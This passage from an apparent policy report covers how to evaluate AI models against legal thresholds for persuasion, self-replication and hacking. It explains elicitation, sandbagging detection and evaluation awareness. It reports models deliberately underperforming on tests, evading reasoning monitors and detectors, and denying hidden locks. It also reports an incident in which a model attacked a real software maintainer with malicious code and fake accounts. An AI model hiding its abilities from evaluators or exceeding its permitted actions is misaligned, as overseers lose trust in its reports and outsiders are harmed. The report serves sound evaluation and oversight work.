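The experiments give some information about the first two. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. The most persuasive was to give people a lot of facts and evidence, which was 27 per cent more persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. But accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When told to use facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62 per cent were accurate. With other instructions it made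 fewer than 10, of which 78 per cent were accurate.

When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. That suggests the errors were a by-product of making so many claims rather than the source of the model's persuasiveness. However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of how persuasive a model could be if it lied much more. Checking each claim also misses deception by omission, where every fact is true but the model leaves out all the facts on the other side.

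Exploitation is much harder to study. Giving the models information about a participant's views, age and politics added less than half a point on average. This is reassuring about political advertising, but knowing someone's age and party is very different from knowing that they are grieving. In a representative survey of 2,028 people, the UK AI Security Institute found that a third had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. We can learn little from a nine-minute political conversation with a stranger about the influence of a chatbot that someone has confided in for months. An experiment that deliberately exploited such people would be unethical.

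Evaluators could separate these kinds of influence better than they usually do. They could compare two versions of the same model, one free to say anything and the other limited to accurate and balanced statements. If the first moves people by 12 points and the second by 10, only 2 points come from methods that a law might reasonably forbid. Evaluators could also explain to participants afterwards how the model tried to persuade them, correct its errors, and measure how much of the effect remains. People who were convinced by a good argument should mostly stay convinced.

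A third option is to measure whether people end up better informed. In another experiment, the UK AI Security Institute compared people who used conversational AI to research political issues with people who searched the internet themselves. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost exactly the same amount. The models weren't being used to persuade anyone, so the result applies to ordinary use and doesn't show what a propagandist could do with them.

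### How the law treats persuasion

The EU's Code lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, and its reference to strategic distortion seems to exclude honest argument. The Code covers manipulation of both large populations and powerful decision-makers, which require different tests. An average shift of 2 points could matter across 10 million voters, but we could infer almost nothing from it about whether a model could persuade a particular minister to make a disastrous decision.

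SB 53 doesn't mention manipulation. A model's persuasion would count only if it contributed to a catastrophe, as the law defines it, in one of the ways the law lists. For example, it would count if the model committed extortion without meaningful human oversight and caused more than $1 billion in damage. A political campaign that used a model to mislead millions of voters would almost certainly fall outside the law's definition, since people would be directing the model and the deception wouldn't necessarily cause deaths or property loss.

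California could still enforce a company's own promises. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025 and kept it in the April 2026 version. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes Google's definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". Google DeepMind (2026) calls the harmful manipulation level "exploratory" and says it used the related evaluations to test Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also covers harmful manipulation.

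Google's definition is closer to a test than the Code's, because it covers behaviour and limits the contexts. But it doesn't quantify "substantially", and only the word "misused" distinguishes a model that misleads people from one that convinces them with evidence.

### What a measurable definition would need

A legal definition of replication has to specify what the model copies, where it starts, what obstacles it faces and how long the copy must last. A workable definition might require a model to start on an ordinary rented server with $1,000 and no human help, and set up a copy of itself on a machine that meets a named security standard. The copy would have to be running a week later and be able to repeat the process. The model would meet the threshold if it succeeded in at least 1 of 20 attempts, not counting refusals.

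Under that definition, Claude Opus 4.6's 81 per cent wouldn't count, because the model copied Qwen's weights onto an undefended machine and nobody checked whether the copy lasted. Lawmakers might reasonably want it to count if they are worried about agents spreading across the internet, since it then hardly matters whose weights the agents use. But if they are worried about a developer losing control of its most capable model, only that model's own weights matter, and the definition should require the test to start inside the developer's network, where those weights are.

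Testing the week-long requirement in a closed network would be expensive but possible. Evaluators could save time by starting some runs from the point earlier runs had reached, as Air and colleagues did when they tested whether copies could make further copies. Evaluators would still have to make the network realistic, and the developer could argue that it was easier to attack than a real one.

For persuasion, the definition has to specify who is tested, what the model is compared with, how large and lasting the effect must be, and which means are forbidden. It might cover a model that, in a randomised trial on adults from the affected population, raises belief in false statements by at least 5 points more than a version of the same model limited to accurate and balanced statements, with at least half the difference remaining after a month. This definition would exclude honest argument, but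 it would also miss manipulation that works through emotion without changing any factual belief. A law aimed at companion chatbots would therefore need a separate measure, such as how much money people spend or whether they follow harmful advice.

Setting the threshold at 5 points is a political choice that the experiments can't settle, but lawmakers could use the results to get some idea of what different thresholds mean. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the gap between reading a short message and having a conversation was about 3 points, and the average effect of a conversation was 9.4 points.

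Both definitions would also have to specify how hard the evaluator must try to draw out the model's capability. A persuasion test on the ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B would have found an effect of about 6 points, although anyone who downloaded the model could have raised it to 9. The replication tests used general-purpose scaffolds not tuned for the task, and Air and colleagues think better ones could plausibly have raised the success rates.

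## How much can a test understate what a model can do?

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the evaluator didn't bring that ability out. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, computing power or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and what it could achieve with better elicitation.

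Nobody can measure the full gap between a model's test score and what it can do, because that would require knowing the best score that any method could produce, including methods nobody has invented yet. If a model scores 20 per cent with a simple scaffold and another team gets 35 per cent with a better one, the first test understated the model's ability by at least 15 points. If a third team tries to beat 35 per cent and fails, the gap might be exactly 15 points, or the team might have missed a better method.

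The 15 points are a valid lower limit only if the second team developed its scaffold on different tasks from the ones it scored. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the EU, warns that elicitation can overfit. An evaluator who keeps adjusting a prompt until the model passes particular questions may learn little about how the model would do on others.

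### What each method adds

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to compare the methods. They converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. If a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given a new tool matches an unaided model trained with 5 × 10²⁴, the gain is 5. Most of the methods they studied had gains above 5, and many were above 20. These figures are rough because they rely on other people's published results.

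Changing the prompt is the cheapest method. Showing a model a few solved examples produced a gain of more than 26 on one set of language tests, though less on others. Telling a model to think step by step produced a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks. Current models usually reason at length without being told to, so that instruction probably adds much less now.

Tools let a model look things up and check its work. Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute.

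Evidence on scaffolds is more mixed. METR (2024) ran GPT-4 on 195 tasks, mostly programming, computer administration and difficult questions. With a basic scaffold, it succeeded 30 per cent of the time. METR then added better tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one, so an evaluator can accidentally lower a score by picking a well-known scaffold.

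Allowing more attempts also raises scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models from Anthropic and OpenAI submit many answers in a single run. Compared with counting only the first answer, this added 6 points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects. On the exam, the gain was 25 points when the models learned after each answer whether it was right, and 9 when they didn't.

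These gains partly reflect generous scoring, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most of the benchmarks. Whether generous scoring is appropriate depends on the threat. A hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, but a novice with ten laboratory procedures may have no way to tell which one is right.

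### More tokens, more hacking

The largest recent gains in hacking tests have come from letting models work longer. Evaluators usually set the limit in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In 2024, METR's agents did no better with more than 500,000 tokens per task, so a larger budget would have wasted money.

This has changed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular gave newer models far larger token budgets on their private hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that the models solved about 8 per cent of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the share of tasks solved.

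AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million tokens and 30 per cent at 50 million. If each doubling of the token budget adds the same amount, it adds about 5.4 percentage points. The model would then cross a legal threshold of 20 per cent at about 14 million tokens. A company that stopped testing at 10 million would measure about 17.5 per cent and could truthfully report that its model was below the threshold.

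AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, measures the same effect by estimating how long a hacking task can take a skilled person before a model's success rate falls below 80 per cent. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure seems to be an extrapolation, because AISI has said elsewhere that the longest task in this set would take a person 12 hours. Two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded nearly every time on the set's longest tasks even at 2.5 million tokens, so better elicitation can't reveal much more about such models without harder tasks.

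Larger token budgets help much more on some tests than on others. McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, from 16,000 tokens to 10 million and gained only 0.3 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test that evaluators already run with up to about 16 million tokens, nearly doubling the budget also added 0.3 points. Scores on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam each rose about 12 points when the budget was raised beyond its usual level. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. The hacking results are therefore weak evidence that biology tests have understated models by a similar amount.

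### Refusals and further training

Refusals can greatly lower a model's test score. GPT-5.4's success rate in the replication tests more than doubled when Air and colleagues excluded the runs it refused, though it might have succeeded less often on those runs if it had attempted them. METR (2024), in guidelines for evaluators, classes refusals as "spurious" failures, along with software bugs, because a small amount of further training would probably stop the model from refusing. A developer can avoid most of the problem by testing a helpful-only model.

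Further training can raise a model's score more than any scaffold. METR also tested the raw version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, and it succeeded in only 5 per cent of the 195 tasks. OpenAI's further training raised this to 30 per cent, an improvement about as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw version, so the true effect may be smaller. Still, a developer that tests a half-finished model could get a score far below what the finished model would achieve.

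An evaluator can also train a finished model on tasks similar to the test. This sometimes teaches the model a new ability instead of revealing an old one, but the difference matters little if a misuser could do the same training. Davidson and colleagues found that such training typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training run, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. For GPT-4, whose training compute cost an estimated $50 million, those shares would be $500,000 and $5,000.

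### How hard must an evaluator try?

Appendix 3.2 of the EU's Code of Practice, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires developers to use "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation. At a minimum, this must match what the relevant misusers could achieve, and the tools and scaffolds that developers expect customers to have. Because matching misusers is only a minimum, a developer probably can't defend a weak test by arguing that most misusers are unskilled.

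The Code's rules on protecting a model from theft define one kind of attacker, a group comparable to ten experienced security professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. The appendix doesn't describe any misuser, so an evaluator could borrow this description for a hacking test. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10, so a tenth of the group's money would pay for roughly 10,000 runs. AISI's data had five attempts per task. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts would almost certainly fail in all five, but the group could expect about ten successes in its 10,000 runs.

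For an attacker of this kind, a checklist might look like this:

1. Write down the attacker's skills, money and time, and what customers will be able to do with the model.
2. Use the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and fix any remaining refusals before scoring.
3. List the tools: a command line, a programming language, a way to summarise earlier work during long runs, the best public scaffold, and anything the developer plans to sell with the model.
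4. Set a budget, such as 50 million tokens per attempt, 20 attempts per task, four weeks of staff time and a stated amount of further training.
5. Improve the prompts and scaffold on practice tasks, and keep the scored tasks separate.
6. Keep doubling the token budget until a doubling adds almost nothing, or until a run costs more than the attacker could pay.
7. Record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends.

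This needn't be very expensive. AISI's set of 71 short hacking tasks would take 1,420 runs. At $10 each, those would cost about $14,000, plus staff time and any further training.

For the stopping rule, "almost nothing" can be defined using McFadyen and colleagues' threshold for weak growth, which is less than 1 percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. The last doubling must therefore add less than 0.3 points. In a test with 500 runs, two new successes during that doubling would be enough to keep the test going. This is strict, but continuing a test unnecessarily would usually cost only some money. By this standard, all ten models tested on AISI's set of short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, so an evaluator should not have stopped there.

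Irregular has suggested tracking the cost per success instead, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If 100 runs at $10 each produce five successes, the cost per success is $200. This figure usually falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens are going to runs that are already hopeless. Stopping at the lowest point is sensible for estimating what a typical criminal would pay, but it could understate what a government would achieve, since a government may be willing to pay more per success.

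Evaluators also need a rule for when to stop spending staff time on raising a model's score. METR recommends that they fix every spurious failure and then work on the real ones, such as mistakes in technical reasoning. They can stop when they have dealt with all the major types of failure, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Ideally, another team later checks this by trying to beat the score. METR called these recommendations informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

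The threshold itself should also mention elicitation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets a hacking threshold at an "elicited" model that can solve, half the time, challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. This is clearer than most companies' wording, but the definition doesn't give a token budget. AISI's estimates of 2 and 14 hours use a stricter success rate, but they suggest that the same model could fall on either side of an eight-hour line depending on the budget.

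### Allowing for later improvements

A model can become more capable after its test, even if its weights don't change, because somebody writes a better scaffold or computing gets cheaper. If each doubling of the token budget adds about 5 points to the model's score, then halving the price of tokens adds about 5 points for an attacker with a fixed amount of money.

The Code's safety margin has to cover such improvements, and the most direct way to estimate them is to retest old models. A developer takes a model it released a year ago and reruns the original tasks with today's scaffolds and budgets. Suppose three past models gained 6, 9 and 15 points this way. If the threshold is 60, a cautious developer would allow for 15 points and treat any new model that scores 45 or more as having reached the threshold. Davidson and colleagues call this kind of allowance a "safety buffer". The developer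 adds it to any margin for chance variation in the score.

Three models is a very small sample, and new models may improve more than old ones did. AISI found that newer models generally gain more from a larger token budget. Over the past year, the best models' hacking ability grew about 60 per cent faster when AISI measured it at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. But McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models tend to gain less from splitting a budget across separate attempts. A developer with enough data should therefore estimate the allowance for each method separately.

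A developer could also estimate the allowance from compute-equivalent gains. If later improvements typically help as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, the developer could estimate how a model trained with five times as much compute would score. A regulator shouldn't rely on this method alone, because compute predicts some abilities poorly. In the persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues, differences in later training mattered more than a tenfold increase in compute.

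*Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* tries to project the gains from later improvements directly, but by its own description it contains a lot of guesswork.

### When to test again

Under the Code, a developer must update its report to the AI Office when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power at the time of use, a serious incident, and a material improvement in evaluation methods. If the developer changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change, but it can reuse parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate.

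The developer must also update its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. One exception is for a model whose capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" haven't changed. A company that hasn't changed a model's weights would have a weak claim to this exception if outsiders had built a much better scaffold, because the Code counts access to tools and computing power among a model's affordances.

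Retesting is much less useful once a model's weights are public, because the developer can't recall the copies if it learns that the model has become dangerous. The developer also can't imitate everyone who might improve the model. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* makes this point about "the entirety of the ML research community" and suggests forecasting improvements and repeating the tests periodically. The forecast matters more for public weights, so before release the developer needs a larger allowance for future improvements.

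### What companies disclose

Outsiders can judge a low score only if they know how hard the company tried to elicit the model's best performance. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had disclosed about elicitation for models available in late 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some of their methods. The entry for each of the other five, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, is "Not Mentioned".

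Anthropic reported that it used flexible token limits in its hacking tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that in its weapons tests it used helpful-only models and revised prompts after failures. Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in its hacking tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI reported 12 in its hacking tests for GPT-5. OpenAI also said it used helpful-only versions, scaffolds and special prompts where relevant, but it didn't specify which tests used which method, so another laboratory would struggle to repeat those tests from the description.

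The five other companies may have elicited their models well without reporting it. But Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.6 have public weights, so they are among the easiest models for outsiders to improve, and they are also the ones whose elicitation the public knows least about. AISI recommends publishing the whole curve of scores against token budgets, which would at least show whether a model was still improving when the test stopped.

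### Does strong elicitation exaggerate the danger?

A developer could object that such thorough testing measures a threat that hardly exists. Few criminals can build a good scaffold, train a model further or use 50 million tokens on each attempt, and members of the public can't normally access a helpful-only model. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices often scored lower than the models they were using. An expert team's score might therefore be a poor guide to what an ordinary person could do with the same model.

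This is a good objection to treating an elicited score as an estimate of current risk, but a weaker one to using the score for a capability threshold, because one competent person can publish a scaffold that thousands of others then download. Money is also a small obstacle when an average run costs $10. And some of the relevant misusers are highly skilled, including governments that might steal the weights.

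Strong elicitation also makes it harder for a company to pass by adjusting its model to fail particular tests, which is one reason METR gives for requiring it.

Evaluators can answer much of the objection by reporting more than one score. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* points out that malicious actors differ in skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. An evaluator could therefore test the public version with simple prompts, then a version with a good public scaffold, and finally a helpful-only version with further training and a large budget.

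The relevant score depends on the threshold. Anthropic's CB-1 concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, so an evaluator shouldn't assume that they can train a model or recognise the one correct answer among ten. CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams, so a realistic test uses the strongest elicitation.

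## How can evaluators tell when a model underperforms on purpose?

Better elicitation recovers ability that an evaluator failed to bring out, but may not recover ability that a model or its developer is hiding. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging. Apollo Research observed some sandbagging in GPT-5.3-Codex, on questions about the model's capabilities in subjects such as biology. Evaluators have several ways to look for sandbagging, but none can rule it out.

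### Four causes of a low score

Suppose a company's threshold is 60 correct answers out of 100 virology questions, and four models each get 30, for different reasons that the score doesn't show. The first model doesn't know the answers. The second knows them but refuses to give them, sometimes only by replying vaguely. The third gets questions wrong because its own reasoning, or a tendency it picked up in training, leads it to avoid a high score. The fourth gets them wrong because somebody at the company trained it to fail tests like this one.

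Refusal is the easiest of these to identify. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models frequently refused to take part. An evaluator who counted only completed tasks might have mistaken those refusals for inability or sabotage.

It shouldn't matter for the threshold why a capable model scored 30, but it matters a great deal for the developer's liability, because only a failure that someone arranged involves human intent to deceive. If the model sandbagged without anyone's knowledge, the company may have been misled as much as the regulator. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a company that had looked for sandbagging and found none could probably rely on that exemption.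 A company that arranged the failure could not, and would be more like the carmakers whose software recognised emissions tests.

Proving that a model has a hidden ability doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that a developer could cause sandbagging by accident. For example, it might try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model but only suppress it, or train a model not to refuse and end up with one that quietly gives worse answers. A court would need training records, internal messages or witnesses to tell an accident from fraud.

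### What gives a sandbagger away

Evaluators don't know a model's true ability, so they look for inconsistent scores. A model warrants further checks if it does very well in molecular biology but badly in virology, or if it scores far below the previous version. Evaluators can also ask the same question in different ways. *Playing dumb*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared biosecurity questions worded formally, like a test, with the same questions worded casually, as an ordinary user might ask them. Models instructed to underperform differed in accuracy by more than 50 per cent between the two versions.

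*Same Question, Different Lies* proposes a related check that compares a model's answers to paraphrases of the same question. A model that doesn't understand a topic tends to be confused in the same way each time, whereas a model that feigns ignorance has to choose how to appear weak, and its choices may differ between paraphrases.

Another approach is to give a model easy, harmless questions and label them as a test of dangerous capabilities. *Propensities Please* (2026) compared answers with and without such a label. Evaluators already know the model can answer the questions, so a lower score with the label is good evidence of sandbagging. The comparison shows a tendency to sandbag, but it doesn't measure how much dangerous ability the model has.

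A score far below chance on a multiple-choice test can show that a model is underperforming on purpose. Psychologists use such tests to detect faked memory loss, because someone who knows none of the answers will still guess some correctly. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 correct answers on average, and a guesser would get 15 or fewer only about 1 per cent of the time. A model that scores 10 almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

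Checking for below-chance scores catches only clumsy sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small models told to underperform favoured options in certain positions rather than avoiding the right answers. That pattern is suspicious, but it doesn't push the score below chance. A more capable model could aim for a believable score, such as 40%.

Evaluators can check more directly by training the model further on a handful of correct examples. A model that lacks the ability shouldn't learn much from so few, so a large jump in its score suggests that it already had the ability.

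Evaluators can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that some models wrote that they intended to underperform but then produced correct code, so their scores alone wouldn't have revealed the intention. But models don't always write down what drives their answers. In a 2025 experiment by Li and Siegel, models that knew another model was monitoring their reasoning still underperformed on purpose without being detected 16 to 36 per cent of the time.

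Finally, evaluators with access to a model's internals can use a probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers the model computes as it runs. They might train a probe to recognize the pattern that accompanies a false statement, then use it to check for that pattern during a test.

### From locked models to auditing games

Van der Weij and colleagues brought the term sandbagging into AI evaluation in 2024. They showed that leading models could be instructed or trained to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while performing normally on other tests. A developer could therefore publish accurate general benchmark scores alongside a falsely low weapons score without any obvious conflict between them.

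In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues studied "password-locked" models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a secret string. Because the researchers had the password, they could measure the hidden ability exactly and check whether a method recovered all of it. Training on a few correct demonstrations was often enough to do so. In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting failed against some locks and only further training recovered the ability.

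In these experiments the researchers knew which models were hiding something. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested the more realistic case in which evaluators don't know. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on some tests. The other three were honest, though two of them had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as switching languages. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

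The investigators classified only one of the five models correctly after 160 hours of work reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. They identified one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three honest models. They also wrote that they were confident that Cedar, the sandbagging model they had missed, was the only one fit for release.

They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training exposed Cedar as a sandbagger and cleared one honest model, but they withdrew their correct accusation against the other sandbagger and still accused two honest models. Their final verdicts were correct for two of the five models, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each.

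Lack of time explains part of this. After the game, the researchers found that training on a single correct example of a task recovered the full ability of both sandbaggers, while training on other tasks or against refusals did not. However, training on a single example sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score didn't prove sandbagging.

That ambiguity hardly matters for a capability threshold. If a model scores 30 before training on one example and 65 afterward, it has reached a threshold of 60, whether it was hiding the ability or only needed to see the format. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, which is easier than detecting it. The ambiguity would matter in a fraud case, where the state has to show that somebody hid the ability.

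This remedy has limits. Somebody has to supply a correct example, which is easy for an exam question but may be impossible for a new kind of weapon. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for reasons of its own. The training conditions must also closely match the test conditions. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained a sandbagging model on 50 correct solutions to mathematics problems under conditions in which it didn't sandbag. Its score in the sandbagging condition fell from 4 to 1 per cent.

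### What newer detectors catch

Any outsider can use a detector that reads only a model's answers, but some of the best results from such detectors have not held up under closer examination. One caught 89 per cent of sandbagged answers when the honest answers came from different models. When Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues compared honest and sandbagged answers from the same model in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, the detector caught only 2 per cent, because it had learned to recognise which model was writing.

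Soopal and colleagues tested what happens when the developer of a sandbagging model knows how the detector works. They measured the detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen sandbagged answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Their text detector's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.56 after they revised the model twice to avoid detection, although the model was still hiding most of its ability.

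Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging results for probes in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on about 163,000 conversations, some of which contained statements that the model had reason to believe were false. The test was hard because two models gave the same denial of having a certain hidden goal, but only one was lying. The best probe caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials. However, these probes are trained to detect false statements, and Taylor and colleagues note that a model can underperform on a hacking task without making any. The probes' success with lies about hidden goals is therefore weak evidence that they can detect sandbagging.

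Other researchers have had less success with probes. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* found that each of five simple probes gave reversed signals on at least one unfamiliar dataset, rating honest statements as more deceptive than lies. A probe can also detect the wrong thing. One that Soopal and colleagues built flagged 99 per cent of the examples from honest models that had only received extra training. Nearly every commercial model has had extra training, so a regulator who relied on that probe would flag almost all of them.

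Asking the model directly is no better. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several ordinary models. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 3 and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 6, though three other models made no false confessions. Cedar, the sandbagger from the auditing game, denied being password-locked.

### When a model recognises the test

A model can sandbag selectively only if it can tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness and measure it in three ways. They can ask a model whether a recorded conversation came from a test, search its reasoning for remarks about being tested, or look for the distinction in its internal states.

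Needham and colleagues (2025) set the baseline by asking nine leading models whether each of 1,000 records, drawn from 61 sources, came from a test or from real use. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records in which a model worked as an agent with tools. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *EvalDetectBench* with newer models and different records. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies scored highest in its family.

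The 0.89 isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.83, because the result depends heavily on the method. Li and colleagues found that using one fixed set of questions for every model could lower a model's score by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between their best and worst models. Every model that judged the conversations also rated those written by Claude models as more like real use.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider the possibility unprompted, so evaluators can search its reasoning for remarks about being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. This method gives only a minimum estimate of how often a model recognises tests, because it may do so without writing it down, a problem for which Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's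 April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite the card for Claude Opus 4.7 among the evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour, since models behaved differently on safety tests when researchers altered the internal states associated with that awareness.

Models also make the opposite mistake of treating real situations as tests. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6.1 Sol reports a 0.76 per cent rate of reasoning about being in a simulation during real work inside the company. The consequences can be serious. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It described the people it was targeting as "personas". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*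 (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the model's 43 runs.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which AISI published in October, replayed the incident in a simulation. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to the model's notes, stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers stopped and asked it, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. Evaluators therefore could not infer its conduct during a long task from its answers to a question.

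The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, the company's newer Claude Opus 5.5 in none, and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models behave better or are better at noticing tests. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, so its 32 per cent rate may not predict its behaviour on a real network.

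Those are tests of behaviour, but a model's awareness of being tested also makes capability tests a less reliable guide to its real-world ability, even if it hides nothing. A hacking exercise has a solution, so a model that recognises the exercise has a reason to keep looking when a real intruder might give up. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, about a third of its answers included the argument that an exercise must be solvable. That assumption could be false on a real network, so the test might overstate the model's ability. A model could also use what it has learned about such tests, for instance to look for the answer key. Or it might put less effort into a task it treats as artificial, and the test would then understate its ability.

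Evaluators can reduce the problem by building tests from real tasks and reporting how easily the model recognises each test, as Li and colleagues recommend. If a model recognises a test 95 per cent of the time, readers know to be careful about applying the score to ordinary use.

### What an evaluator can truthfully attest

No current method can show that a model didn't sandbag. An evaluator who finds no sign of sandbagging can report which checks were run, on which version of the model, and how those checks performed on models known to be sandbagging. For example, the evaluator could write that three named checks raised no alarm, and that in trials the same checks caught 31 of 40 sandbagging models and wrongly flagged 3 of 40 honest ones.

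The higher a check's detection rate, the more a clean result lowers the chance that a model is sandbagging. Suppose that chance is 10 per cent before any checks. If a check catches 94 per cent of sandbaggers with 3 per cent false alarms, a clean result reduces the chance to about 0.7 per cent. If it catches only 10 per cent with the same false alarm rate, the chance falls only to 9.3 per cent. The first pair of rates comes from the hidden-goal test by Hollinsworth and colleagues, applied here to whole models instead of single denials, and the second pair is hypothetical.

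Nobody yet has good estimates of how often the best methods detect sandbagging. Training on one example worked on both sandbagging models in AISI's final game, but a method that worked on only 22 per cent of such models would still succeed twice in a row about 5 per cent of the time. Taylor and colleagues say they had too few models, and only one team of investigators, so they can't estimate rates.

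A detection rate measured on accidental or clumsy sandbagging is also a poor guide to how well a check would catch a dishonest developer, who can study a published check and train the model to pass it. A regulator could keep some checks secret, or choose them only after the developer has handed over the final model. The European Commission can demand a model's weights, which would let an evaluator train the model and examine its internal states without relying on the company. An evaluator who recovered a hidden ability this way could attest only that the model had it. Investigators with access to the company's records and staff would have to determine whether someone there caused the model to hide it.

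## When does a score justify saying that a threshold has been crossed?

Even if an evaluator has elicited a model's capabilities well and found no sign of sandbagging, the score is still uncertain. It comes from a limited number of tasks, and another set of tasks, or the same set run again, would have given a somewhat different score. The evaluator therefore needs a decision rule that allows for this uncertainty.

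### Six tasks out of fifty

Suppose a law treats a model as dangerous if it can solve at least 20 per cent of hacking tasks of a certain kind. A laboratory gives a model 50 of these tasks and it solves 6, or 12 per cent, which is below the threshold. However, a model that can solve 20 per cent of such tasks would, by chance, solve 6 or fewer out of 50 about one time in ten.

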